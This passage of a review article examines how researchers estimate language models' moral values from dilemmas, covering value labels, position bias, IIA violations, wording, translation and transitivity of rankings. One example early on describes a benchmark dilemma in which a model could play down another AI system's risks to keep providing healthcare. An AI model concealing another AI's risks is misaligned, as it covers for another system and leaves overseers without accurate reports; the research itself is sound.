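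Real labels overlap in more complicated ways. In one AIRiskDilemmas story, a model must decide whether to play down another AI system's risks so that it can keep providing healthcare. Playing them down is labelled with care and protection, and reporting them accurately is labelled with protection, professionalism and truthfulness. Both actions carry the protection label because one protects today's patients and the other protects people from a dangerous system. Choosing the accurate report counts in favour of both professionalism and truthfulness, although either value alone might have led to that choice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses these dilemmas to study a training method, notes that one action can carry several values.

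Chen and colleagues give each option a single value. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the options in the story still involve several values, which they list as a limitation of their study. Another solution is to keep only dilemmas whose two sides express directly opposing values, but this excludes most of the conflicts in ordinary life. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label the two sides of 200 dilemmas with Schwartz's values, which are arranged in a circle with competing motives opposite each other. The model placed the two sides opposite each other in only 57 of the dilemmas.

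### What the labels leave out

Two stories with the same labels can differ in almost everything that matters to the choice. For example, a lie may spare someone's feelings or cover up a crime, may be legal or illegal, and may be certain to work or likely to fail.

The actions also vary in how extreme they are. In an example from *Right vs. Right*, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. The loyal action is to keep his secret, and the truthful one is to confront him and urge him to confess, which is much milder than telling his wife. Some of the 93 per cent for truth may come from truthful options like this one, which give up little loyalty.

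A constant weight can appear to vary when the stakes in each story aren't measured. Suppose a model gives honesty a weight of 1 everywhere and subtracts 0.5 for each unit of harm. In workplace stories, honesty typically causes a colleague three units of harm, so its net advantage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the model chooses it 38 per cent of the time. In medical stories, honesty typically prevents one unit of harm, so its net advantage is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the model chooses it 82 per cent of the time. A researcher who only counted how often the model chose honesty would report that it values honesty much more in medicine than at work.

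One remedy is to rate the stakes and include them in the model. For a choice between actions A and B,

log odds of A = Σ *w*ᵥDᵥ + *s*H + *l*L,

where Dᵥ is 1 if only A carries the value *v*, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. H is the difference between the two actions in harm prevented, and L is 1 if only A is legal and −1 if only B is. In the example, this would recover the weight of 1 for honesty, provided that harm also varies within each topic. The Reddit dilemmas would be a good place to start, because the dataset already lists costs and benefits for each option. But people or models have to supply the ratings, and if these are noisy, the regression removes only part of the bias.

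The clinical study gives some idea of how much the labels leave out. In its published profile for GPT-5.2, beneficence has 68 per cent of the weight and autonomy has 6 per cent. Chandak and colleagues magnify the differences between values by dividing each logit weight by 0.262 before converting it to a percentage. The original logit weights for beneficence and autonomy differ by about 0.63. If one option promotes beneficence, the other promotes autonomy and nothing else differs, the fitted logit implies only a 65 per cent chance that GPT-5.2 will choose beneficence. Yet GPT-5.2 gave practically the same recommendation every time in 80 per cent of the cases, so something other than the four labels must determine its choice in many of them.

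Editing one feature of a story at a time is more reliable than adding regressors, because everything else in the story stays the same. Chandak and colleagues did this by reversing phrases that carried a value, so a patient who had wanted treatment A might now want treatment B. Across three models from late 2025 and early 2026, answers differed from the model's usual recommendation 23 per cent of the time after a reversal, compared with 3 per cent when the original question was repeated. The values in the text clearly influence the choice, though most recommendations did not change.

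Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh added a bad outcome to the action a model had chosen and a good outcome to the other. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6 per cent of stories and the small Qwen2 7B in 31.9 per cent. The researchers conclude that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that duties hold whatever the consequences. But whether a model switches depends on how strongly it preferred its first choice, as well as on the weight it gives to consequences. If the new outcomes shift the difference in utility between the actions by one unit, a model that had preferred its first choice by 0.5 will switch and one that had preferred it by 3 will not, even if both give consequences the same weight.

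The pattern across the four conflicts fits this simpler account. Adding consequences generally changed choices most for justice versus mercy, where preferences were closest to even, and least for truth versus loyalty, where they were most lopsided. Reporting choice probabilities before and after the edit, as well as changes in choice, would help separate the two explanations.

### Does a value have one weight everywhere?

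Using a single score for honesty means assuming that honesty matters about equally at work, in medicine and among friends. Chiu, Wang and colleagues compared value rankings across the five most common settings in their stories. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 and GPT-4o scored 0.69, so each model's rankings were similar across settings but far from identical.

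They found larger shifts when they separated values by who was affected. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher out of 16 when the action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems, and privacy ranked 5.9 places higher. Truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when the action affected other AI systems. The two rankings were more similar in more capable models.

Chen and colleagues also found that all three of their models chose security more often, and growth less often, in the women's forum than in the careers forum. The models may weigh security differently in the two settings, but the word also covers different things. Leaving a threatening partner and keeping a dull job could both count as security, and few people would give them the same weight.

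None of these comparisons holds the stakes constant, so we can't tell from them whether the weights themselves change. The clinical study doesn't measure variation between contexts, as its authors acknowledge. Its profiles also shift between versions of a model. When the team ran the cases on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50, and the weight on autonomy rose from 6 to 12 per cent. With so few cases, a few changed answers can alter a profile substantially.

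### The case for stories

The main argument for stories is that they resemble what people bring to a chatbot. People rarely ask for advice by listing the survivors, the probability of death and whether a lie is involved. A table of such attributes also makes it obvious that somebody is running a test, and it includes only the values the researcher thought of. The Reddit posts yielded thousands of values, including "perseverance in love", which is unlikely to appear in any conjoint study. Stories are therefore better for finding out which conflicts come up and which ones split the models, as care did.

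Choices in stories are also more than noise. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two options, about 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same, far more than for the small models that followed position in the hotel and driving experiments. Like an AMCE, a winning rate predicts a model's choices well over the mix of cases it came from, including their bundled values and unmeasured stakes, but it is not a weight that carries over to other dilemmas.

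Abdel Haq and colleagues combined realism with control by varying a few details within fixed life stories. A researcher could do the same with the story of the unfaithful brother, keeping the plot fixed while varying whether the wife asks directly or suspects nothing, whether the truth comes from the sister or an anonymous letter, and whether the affair is over or ongoing. Estimating honesty's weight separately in each of many such plots would show how much it varies between them.

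## Do option order, extra options and wording change the estimates?

Suppose a language model would give up saving three people in a flood to avoid telling one lie. That rate should stay the same when the option with the lie moves from second place to first, or when the question says "select" instead of "choose", because neither change affects what happens to the people. Adding a workable compromise does change what can happen to them, and explaining what a hotel club serves for breakfast adds information about a room the model is considering, so the model can reasonably answer differently after either edit. When an edit changes an estimate, it therefore matters whether the edit also gave the model a new reason to choose differently.

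### Correcting for position

Swapping two options leaves their content exactly as it was. Buchanan and Foster correct for the effects of position with

Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu′),

where Δu is the log-odds of "A" over "B" in the original order and Δu′ is the same quantity after the swap. A constant bonus for the label "A" cancels out, as in the earlier flood example.

Other studies average the choice probabilities over the two orders, which gives a different result when the bonus is large. Suppose the honest option has a utility 0.5 above the lie's, and the label "A" carries a bonus of 4. When honesty comes first, the log-odds of "A" are 4.5 and the model picks honesty 98.9 per cent of the time. When honesty comes second, they are 3.5 and the model picks honesty 2.9 per cent of the time. The average is 51 per cent, which looks like indifference. Half the difference between the two log-odds recovers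 the true utility gap of 0.5, and without the bonus the model would pick honesty 62 per cent of the time.

| True utility gap | Share without a label bonus | Average share with a bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 51% |
| 2 | 88% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94% |

Averaging doesn't move the point of indifference, because the average is 50 per cent exactly when the true gap is zero. But it flattens the curve on either side, which makes that point hard to find. In the flood example, the share of honest answers should fall from 69 to 6 per cent as the number of extra people the lie saves rises from one to ten. With a label bonus of 4, the averaged share falls only from 52 to 38 per cent.

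The correction needs log-odds, which can't be estimated from a handful of identical replies. In the example, a researcher who collects ten replies in each order has about a two in three chance of getting "A" all twenty times, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster instead add a constant for the label "A" to the logit and estimate it from all the questions together.

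That approach assumes the same bonus in every question, while the half-difference assumes only that the bonus is the same in both orders of one question. The weaker assumption is safer because the bonus can differ between sets of questions. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by an average of 0.3 in the pairs of portfolios that Buchanan and Foster selected for efficiency, but favoured the second by about 1.0 in pairs drawn at random from the same grid.

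Reasoning before answering increased the position bias in all four small models tested. In percentage points of expected return (the bonus divided by the model's scale), first place was worth about 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B when it answered at once and about 14 points after it had reasoned. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias also switched to the second option.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

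In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging a model's answers over the two option orders, which counts choosing the same letter in both orders as indifference. They argue that models have learned to repeat a letter to express indifference when a question doesn't let them say so. Among pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to repeat "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to repeat "B".

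In their example, GPT-4o chose between a sum of money and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, choosing whichever option was listed first. Across many models, the fitted scores also predicted held-out choices much better when the team averaged the two orders. The team calls this strong evidence for its interpretation.

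A fixed bonus for whichever option is labeled "A" would produce the same results. The bonus would decide every comparison in which the true gap between the options is smaller than the bonus, so GPT-4o could prefer $3,000 to the car, or the car to $3,000, and still answer "A" in both orders. Averaging over the two orders would also improve the fit, because it removes an effect unrelated to the outcomes. This would happen whether the true gap is zero or 0.5, so we can't use the better fit to tell which it is.

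Buchanan and Foster's data support part of the claim. They counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same letter after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs that required a trade-off, and in 42 per cent of pairs designed to be equally attractive. Position therefore determines the choice mainly when the model's preference is weak.

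But a model may have a weak preference even when position decides its answer. In the pairs constructed to be equal, the corrected gap still averaged 1.8, ignoring its direction, which would give odds of about six to one without a label bonus. That average includes pairs that position did not decide, so it can't show whether the model had a preference in the pairs that position did decide. A better test would raise the sum of money from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps and read the scores of a model that keeps answering "A". If the model is indifferent, the corrected gap should stay near zero over a range of sums. If a label bonus is hiding a preference, the gap should rise steadily. The scores in the portfolio study did change smoothly as one portfolio improved, which favours the label bonus explanation, at least for choices between investments.

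The dispute affects the exchange rates between lives because averaging shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than big ones. With a bonus of 4, a gap of 0.5 looks like 0.04, while a gap of 6 looks like 2.8. If a model only slightly prefers one nationality to another but responds strongly to the number of lives, averaging could push the exchange rate towards one and make the model look fairer than it is.

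### A third option that nobody should want

Buchanan and Foster also ran consistency checks on their twelve models. Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. The failures occurred when the two portfolios were identical, and when the menu included a third portfolio that was worse than both others.

They score both checks with the same formula,

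index = 2 / (1 + exp(|*g*|)),

which equals 1 when *g* is zero and approaches 0 as *g* grows. For identical portfolios, *g* is the log-odds between the two labels. For the third portfolio, it is the change in the log-odds between the original two, after a correction for position, so this index measures violations of IIA. The last two columns of the table convert each model's average IIA index into a shift, as if it came from a single menu, and then divide the shift by the model's scale. They are rough figures.

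| Model | Identical options | IIA | Shift in log-odds | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
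| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring a label doesn't lead to a worse choice when the portfolios are identical. The IIA violations are more serious. A shift of 2.7 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 15, which would turn an even choice into a 94 to 6 split.

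A larger scale lowers a model's IIA index, because the same change in value produces a larger change in log-odds. Gemma 4 has the lowest index, but its shift is equivalent to less than two points of expected return, compared with about four for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest index. The index also fell with scale in three versions of a model that Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned to scales of 1, 2 and 4. It was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, which corresponds to log-odds shifts of about 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1. The fourfold increase in scale would only have raised the shift from 0.1 to about 0.4, so the third portfolio also changed the values of the largest-scale version more.

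The figures for the GPT and Claude models also include sampling error, because the researchers had to count replies. If a model is evenly split and a researcher samples 50 replies with the third portfolio and 50 without, chance alone typically shifts the log-odds by about 0.3, which gives an index of roughly 0.84.

These shifts matter for trade-off rates because a rate is defined by the point at which the model is indifferent. If a model chooses honesty 99.8 per cent of the time, a shift of 2.7 towards the lie only lowers that to 96 per cent, but the same shift decides the choice when the model is indifferent. In the flood example, each extra person is worth 0.4, so a shift of 2.7 towards honesty would move the point of indifference from three extra people to almost ten.

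Whether the estimated rate moves that far depends on the direction of the shifts. If adding a third option favours honesty in some dilemmas and the lie in others, the shifts partly cancel and mainly add noise, but if it usually favours honesty, the rate rises. The index can't distinguish these cases because it uses the absolute size of each shift. Fitting the logit separately to two-option and three-option menus, much as in Hausman and McFadden's test, would show whether the rate changes.

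People violate IIA too. In the attraction effect, shoppers choose a product more often when the seller adds a similar but plainly worse one, which gives them an easy reason to prefer the product it resembles. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio was worse than both others, so it gave no obvious reason to favour either. The attraction effect therefore doesn't directly explain the shifts.

### Adding a compromise

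Real moral choices rarely have only two options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots and the rest from AIRiskDilemmas. One new option was a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted. The other reframed the problem by introducing a new principle, person or time frame. In the flood example, a compromise might be to tell the truth but start with the worst forecast, and a reframing might be to ask a trusted neighbour to give the warning.

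Human writers wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Fifteen models and a group of human volunteers then chose among the four options, in shuffled order. Five people judged each dilemma. The table shows how often each model and the volunteers picked a new option.

| Chooser | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
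| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| Average of 15 models | 41% | 82% |

Over all 307 dilemmas, people chose a new option about 61 per cent of the time and the models about 60 per cent. These averages are close only because the models chose the new options much less often than people did when humans had written them, and much more often when GPT-5 had. The other models showed nearly the same difference as GPT-5, so GPT-5 recognising its own work does not fully explain it. The models may all prefer the way language models write. GPT-5's options may also have been better, and human raters did prefer its compromises to those of the human writers in a separate comparison. But the people choosing among four options showed little preference between the two sources. As Choi and colleagues note, the two sets also contain different dilemmas, so the cause remains uncertain.

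Under IIA, the original options can lose share when new ones are added, as long as the ratio between them stays the same. If a model chooses to tell the truth 60 per cent of the time and to lie 40 per cent, and the new options then attract 60 per cent of its choices, IIA predicts 24 per cent for the truth and 16 per cent for the lie. A result of 10 per cent for the truth and 30 per cent for the lie would violate IIA, because the new options would have drawn disproportionately from the truth. Choi and colleagues don't report the ratio between the original options before and after adding the new ones, so their results don't show whether IIA failed.

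Independence of irrelevant alternatives is still likely to fail when the added option is a compromise. A model that gives most weight to honesty will probably treat a mostly truthful compromise as a close substitute for the whole truth, while one that gives most weight to the number of people affected may still prefer the lie. As in the red bus/blue bus example, the compromise would then draw more choices from the truth than from the lie, and a logit fitted to pairs would poorly predict choices from the larger set of options.

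The values behind the chosen options changed as well. In the film dilemmas, GPT-5's choices moved towards wisdom by 8.4 percentage points and away from freedom by 7.1. People's choices moved towards wisdom by 5.8 points and away from freedom by only 0.8. These shifts could have occurred even if the weights stayed constant, because the new options carried their own values, which another model had labelled.

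The instructions also affected the result. Under the main prompt, the models had to consider whether an option was ethical, practical and helpful in resolving the conflict. That last criterion favours a compromise almost by definition. When Choi and colleagues used a neutral prompt, all twelve models they retested chose the new options less often. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from 66 to 53 per cent.

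Earlier research on people, cited by Choi and colleagues, also shows that extra options affect choices. In one experiment, 1,745 participants considered dilemmas about war, and 71 per cent chose an intermediate option at least once. In another, people became much less willing to intervene in the standard trolley problem when they could also sacrifice themselves. A weight estimated from two-option dilemmas may therefore be a poor description of how people or models choose when there is a third option.

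### Paraphrases and translations

Mazeika and colleagues report high correlations between wordings, but exchange rates can still change a lot when the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster estimated one such rate, risk aversion β, which is the return a model gives up to avoid a unit of risk. They gave seven open-weight models the same portfolios in two more wordings. One was a compact list, and the other kept full sentences but replaced words such as "choose" with "select". The table shows the estimates of β.

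| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Every model stayed risk-averse, but the order of the models changed. The rank correlation with the original wording is 0.14 for the compact list and 0.57 for the reworded sentences. With only seven models, these correlations are imprecise, and Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of the disagreement. Even so, Qwen 3 14B's rate almost doubled between two wordings that describe the same investments, while the rates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B changed much less.

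The tendency to favour a label also depended on the wording. Ministral's index for identical portfolios rose from 0.09 with the original wording to 0.72 with the compact list, while Gemma 2's fell from 0.80 to 0.17 with the reworded sentences. A position correction estimated with one prompt therefore can't safely be reused with another.

Translation had far larger effects in *Cash or Comfort?*, by Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025). They asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to act as a user's assistant and accept or decline offers of €0.10 to €1,000 for a delay to an appointment. They then fitted a logit to the answers to estimate the price of the delay, which is the payment that the model accepts half the time. These are the prices of a 60-minute wait.

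| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

The models ranked in nearly the same order in French and Dutch as in English, although individual prices rose as much as elevenfold in French and without limit in Dutch. A model might infer from the language where the user lives and what an hour of waiting is worth there. Cedro and colleagues doubt that differences in the cost of living explain the pattern, and such differences could hardly explain why Mixtral turned down €1,000 for an hour's wait.

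A tendency to answer "no" might explain the very high prices in Dutch and Chinese. The question allowed only yes or no, so a model that strongly favoured the Dutch or Chinese word for "no" would give the same answers as one with a very high price. Half of the prompts could instead ask whether the model declines the offer, so that "no" means accepting it. This would separate the two explanations, just as swapping the options separates a preference for an option from a preference for its position.

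Some of the other variations in the study gave the model new information. Delaying a doctor's appointment can matter more than delaying a haircut, so Mixtral's higher price for a doctor (€31.98, against €5.70 for a hairdresser) could be sensible. Switching the prompt from the third person to the first, so that the user was speaking, changed the model's role from making the decision to helping with it. This switch also narrowed the differences between models, reducing the highest price from 55 times the lowest to about seven times.

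No such reason can explain why, in a case the team describes, adding or removing a single space changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer to one offer, even at temperature zero. When a model is nearly indifferent between options, a tiny edit can change its answer, so a researcher needs many wordings to estimate the point of indifference.

### "Should" and "should not"

A leaning towards one answer is easier to detect when a study asks each question both ways. Elkins and Chun (2026) did this for 16 models and 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. Some prompts proposed that he should rob it and others that he should not, and the models had to agree or disagree. A model that agrees with one proposal should normally disagree with the other.

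The study counts a model as endorsing the robbery if it agrees that he should do it or disagrees that he should not. Across all the dilemmas, endorsement by four small open models rose from 24 per cent with "should" to 77 per cent with "should not". For eight commercial models from US companies, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 25 to 34 per cent. For four Chinese models, it fell from 37 to 21 per cent.

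The small models agreed with 24 per cent of the "should" proposals and 23 per cent of the "should not" proposals, so they mostly disagreed with either wording. The 77 per cent therefore does not show that they shifted towards endorsing robbery. Their tendency to disagree resembles a bonus for one label, and the half-difference correction works here too. Applying it to the pooled percentages gives endorsement rates of about 51 per cent for the small models, 29 per cent for the US models and 28 per cent for the Chinese ones. These figures are rough because pooling mixes different models and dilemmas. They suggest that the small models' answers carried almost no information about the actions on average, and that the two commercial groups endorsed the actions at similar rates, although they seemed to react to negation in opposite ways.

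Human readers also checked 198 of the replies. Of the 102 that the automatic count treated as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and in 25 of those the written explanation opposed the action. For example, a model might answer "disagree" to "he should not rob the store" because it disapproves of robbing. The format may have made this mistake more likely, since the models had to answer before explaining why.

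Elkins and Chun used the readers' judgements to estimate endorsement over all the models, and found that it fell from 34 per cent with "should" to 26 per cent with "should not". In the automatic count, with every model weighted equally, it rose from about 28 to 42 per cent. The human-coded sample is small, so its exact figures are uncertain, but they give good reason to doubt that negation made the models more favourable to the actions.

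Endorsement by the small models reached 100 per cent with a longer proposal, that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. Besides reversing the polarity, this wording mentions the daughter's rescue and makes the robbery a condition of it. A model may therefore disagree only because the proposal would leave the daughter without surgery, so Elkins and Chun don't attribute the result to negation alone.

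In trade-off estimates, a model's constant leaning towards "disagree" acts like a constant added to one option. If the leaning were worth 1.2 in the flood example, asking the model only whether the coordinator should lie would double the apparent rate from three people per lie to six. Asking only whether the coordinator should tell the truth would reduce it to zero. Using both proposals equally often and correcting for the leaning would recover the rate of three.

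### Chances of success and chances of failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether models' advice changes when the same odds are described differently, for example as a 60 per cent chance that a treatment will succeed or a 40 per cent chance that it won't. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and gave each one four different probabilities of success. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the user should go ahead, and the models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

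The models' answers changed in 32.4 per cent of cases when the prompt stated the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Answers switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent of cases, and all the other changes involved "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two made up 92 per cent of all changes, so when the wording changed an answer, stating the chance of failure usually made it more cautious.

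If the models had been allowed to answer only "yes" or "no", each "uncertain" answer would have become one or the other. The share of reversals might have been well above 0.63 per cent, but the data don't show by how much. Rates also varied between models, from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63 per cent for GPT-4o mini. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed much more between the two descriptions than between repetitions of the same one, so randomness was not the main cause of the differences.

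People also respond to such descriptions. In the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred a certain outcome to a gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but preferred the gamble when they were described as deaths. The change in wording reversed the majority's choice, which rarely happened with the models in this study, but the tasks and permitted answers were too different to compare the sizes of the effects fairly. The human response is not always a mistake, because someone who mentions the chance of failure without being asked may be hinting that it is higher than expected. A model trained on human writing could have learned to make the same inference.

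When the follow-up stated the probabilities in a standard form, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, which suggests that how the probability was described caused most of the difference. A choice experiment can easily use standard wording too. If one option in the flood dilemma says how many people survive and the other says how many die, the estimated weight on lives will include a reaction to the word "die".

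Using the same wording for every option solves that problem but does not remove every effect of the wording. The models also rated how risky each action was, on a scale from one to five. Describing the odds in terms of failure rather than success raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 per cent, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80 per cent. With the failure wording, the rating therefore fell faster as the chance of success rose. If the models' choices follow the same pattern, the wording changes the weight on probability, and two studies that each use one wording consistently could still estimate different trade-off rates. A researcher can check for this by using both wordings and estimating a separate weight on probability for each.

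## Are the choices consistent enough to reveal a ranking of values?

Suppose that, in a language model's answers, lying is worse than breaking a promise, breaking a promise is worse than stealing, and stealing is worse than lying. No set of numbers can represent these judgements. If *u* measures how wrong each act is, the first two judgements require *u*(lying) > *u*(breaking a promise) > *u*(stealing), but the third requires *u*(stealing) > *u*(lying). Judgements must therefore be transitive for a utility scale to represent them. For a finite list of options, transitivity is also sufficient, provided every pair can be compared.

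Cycles also make trade-off rates inconsistent. Suppose a language model's choices imply that a lie is as bad as two broken promises and a broken promise is as bad as three thefts. In a weighted sum, a lie is then as bad as six thefts. If the model treats stealing as worse than lying when asked directly, no single rate between the two fits all its choices.

### What counts as a ranking when choices vary?

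A model that picks x over y only 70 per cent of the time has no all-or-nothing preference between them, so transitivity must be defined in terms of probabilities. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues use three such definitions. Let P(x, y) be the probability of choosing x over y.

A model has a *majority ranking* if the options can be put in a single order so that, for every pair, it picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time. A *90 per cent ranking* raises that threshold to 90 per cent.

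Under a *mixture of rankings*, the model draws a ranking at random for each choice and follows it. Each ranking is transitive, but the overall choices may not be. If a model uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often, it picks x over y two-thirds of the time, and it picks y over z and z over x at the same rate.

A mixture still limits the probabilities. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. If 90 per cent of the draws put x above y and 90 per cent put y above z, at least 80 per cent must do both, so P(x, z) can't be lower than 0.8. In general,

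P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for any three options in any order. This is the triangle condition.

| P(x, y) | P(y, z) | P(x, z) | Majority ranking | 90 per cent ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | No | No | No |

A model that chooses at random passes both tests, because its majority ranking is a tie between everything and its choices fit a mixture of rankings. Passing either test is therefore weak evidence that a model has values. A decisive model, meanwhile, can fail the mixture test because of a small inconsistency. For example, a model that always chooses A over B and B over C fails if it chooses A over C only 90 per cent of the time.

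With up to five options, a mixture of rankings exists if every triple satisfies the triangle condition. With seven, the probabilities must satisfy further inequalities. Wasson and colleagues avoid checking these by listing all 7! = 5,040 possible rankings and writing each as a list of 21 zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of options. A linear program then searches for a weighted average of these lists that equals the 21 observed probabilities. If none exists, no mixture of rankings can explain the choices.

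### Seven kinds of moral violation

Between January and April 2026, the study asked language models which of two one-sentence scenarios was morally worse, and the models had to answer "1" or "2". Each scenario violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The principles come from moral foundations theory, which explains people's moral judgements by a few distinct concerns. In one scenario a woman throws her cat across the room, and in another a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon.

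Wasson and colleagues sorted 42 scenarios into six groups by how severe people had rated them, and each group had one scenario for each principle. They asked each model about all 21 pairs within a group, in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from the first token of the answer, so sampling error did not affect the results. The last column of the table shows how many cycles are listed in the study's appendix. Each model had 420 triples of scenarios, 35 in each set.

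| Model | Sets with a majority ranking | Sets with a 90 per cent ranking | Sets that fit a mixture | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All (of 60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 | 39 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable structure, but the choices are far from random. Only 1.9 per cent of triples are cyclic, and 60 per cent of sets have a majority ranking. If a model decided every pair by a coin toss and then stuck to its answer, those figures would be 25 and 0.24 per cent.

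Some of the cycles don't look accidental. Both of GPT-5.2's cycles involve the same three scenarios: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had this cycle in both orders.

Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the mixture test, but a set can fail it without being chaotic. At least three of the eight sets with a 90 per cent ranking were among the 47 that failed. This can happen when a model is nearly certain about most pairs and slightly less certain about one.

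The order of the two situations in each pair had a large effect. In 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group, swapping them in every pair changed whether a majority ranking existed. In 26 of the 30, it changed either the ranking or the list of cycles. The other four combinations, three from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, gave the same result in both orders. In Grok's fourth severity group, physical care went from the worst violation to the second-mildest, and most of the other principles also changed rank.

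Position bias could produce such a reversal. If a fixed list of principles determines which situation comes first in each pair, a model that always answers "1" will show a perfectly consistent ranking, and the exact opposite ranking when the situations are swapped. It will pass all three tests both times, even though its answers don't depend on the scenarios.

### What averaging can invent, and what it can recover

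Researchers usually average a model's answers before they look for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of answers, the choices of every model except Llama 4 produced a majority ranking and fitted a mixture of rankings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study.

Averaging can create a ranking that none of the original choices follow, as in this invented example.

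| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | None: x beats y, y beats z, z beats x |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | None: y beats x, z beats y, x beats z |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | x, y, z |

Neither set fits a mixture of rankings, but their average does. If two sets each fit a mixture, their average always does too, because the average of two mixtures is itself a mixture. Majority rankings, however, can appear or disappear when sets are averaged. Llama 4 had a majority ranking in four of its 12 sets, and no set had more than five cycles, but its averaged choices had 11 cycles among 35 triples, compared with about nine expected from random answers.

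GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth severity group, in both orders. For this model, Wasson and colleagues go too far in calling the averaged rankings an artefact that matches no individual set.

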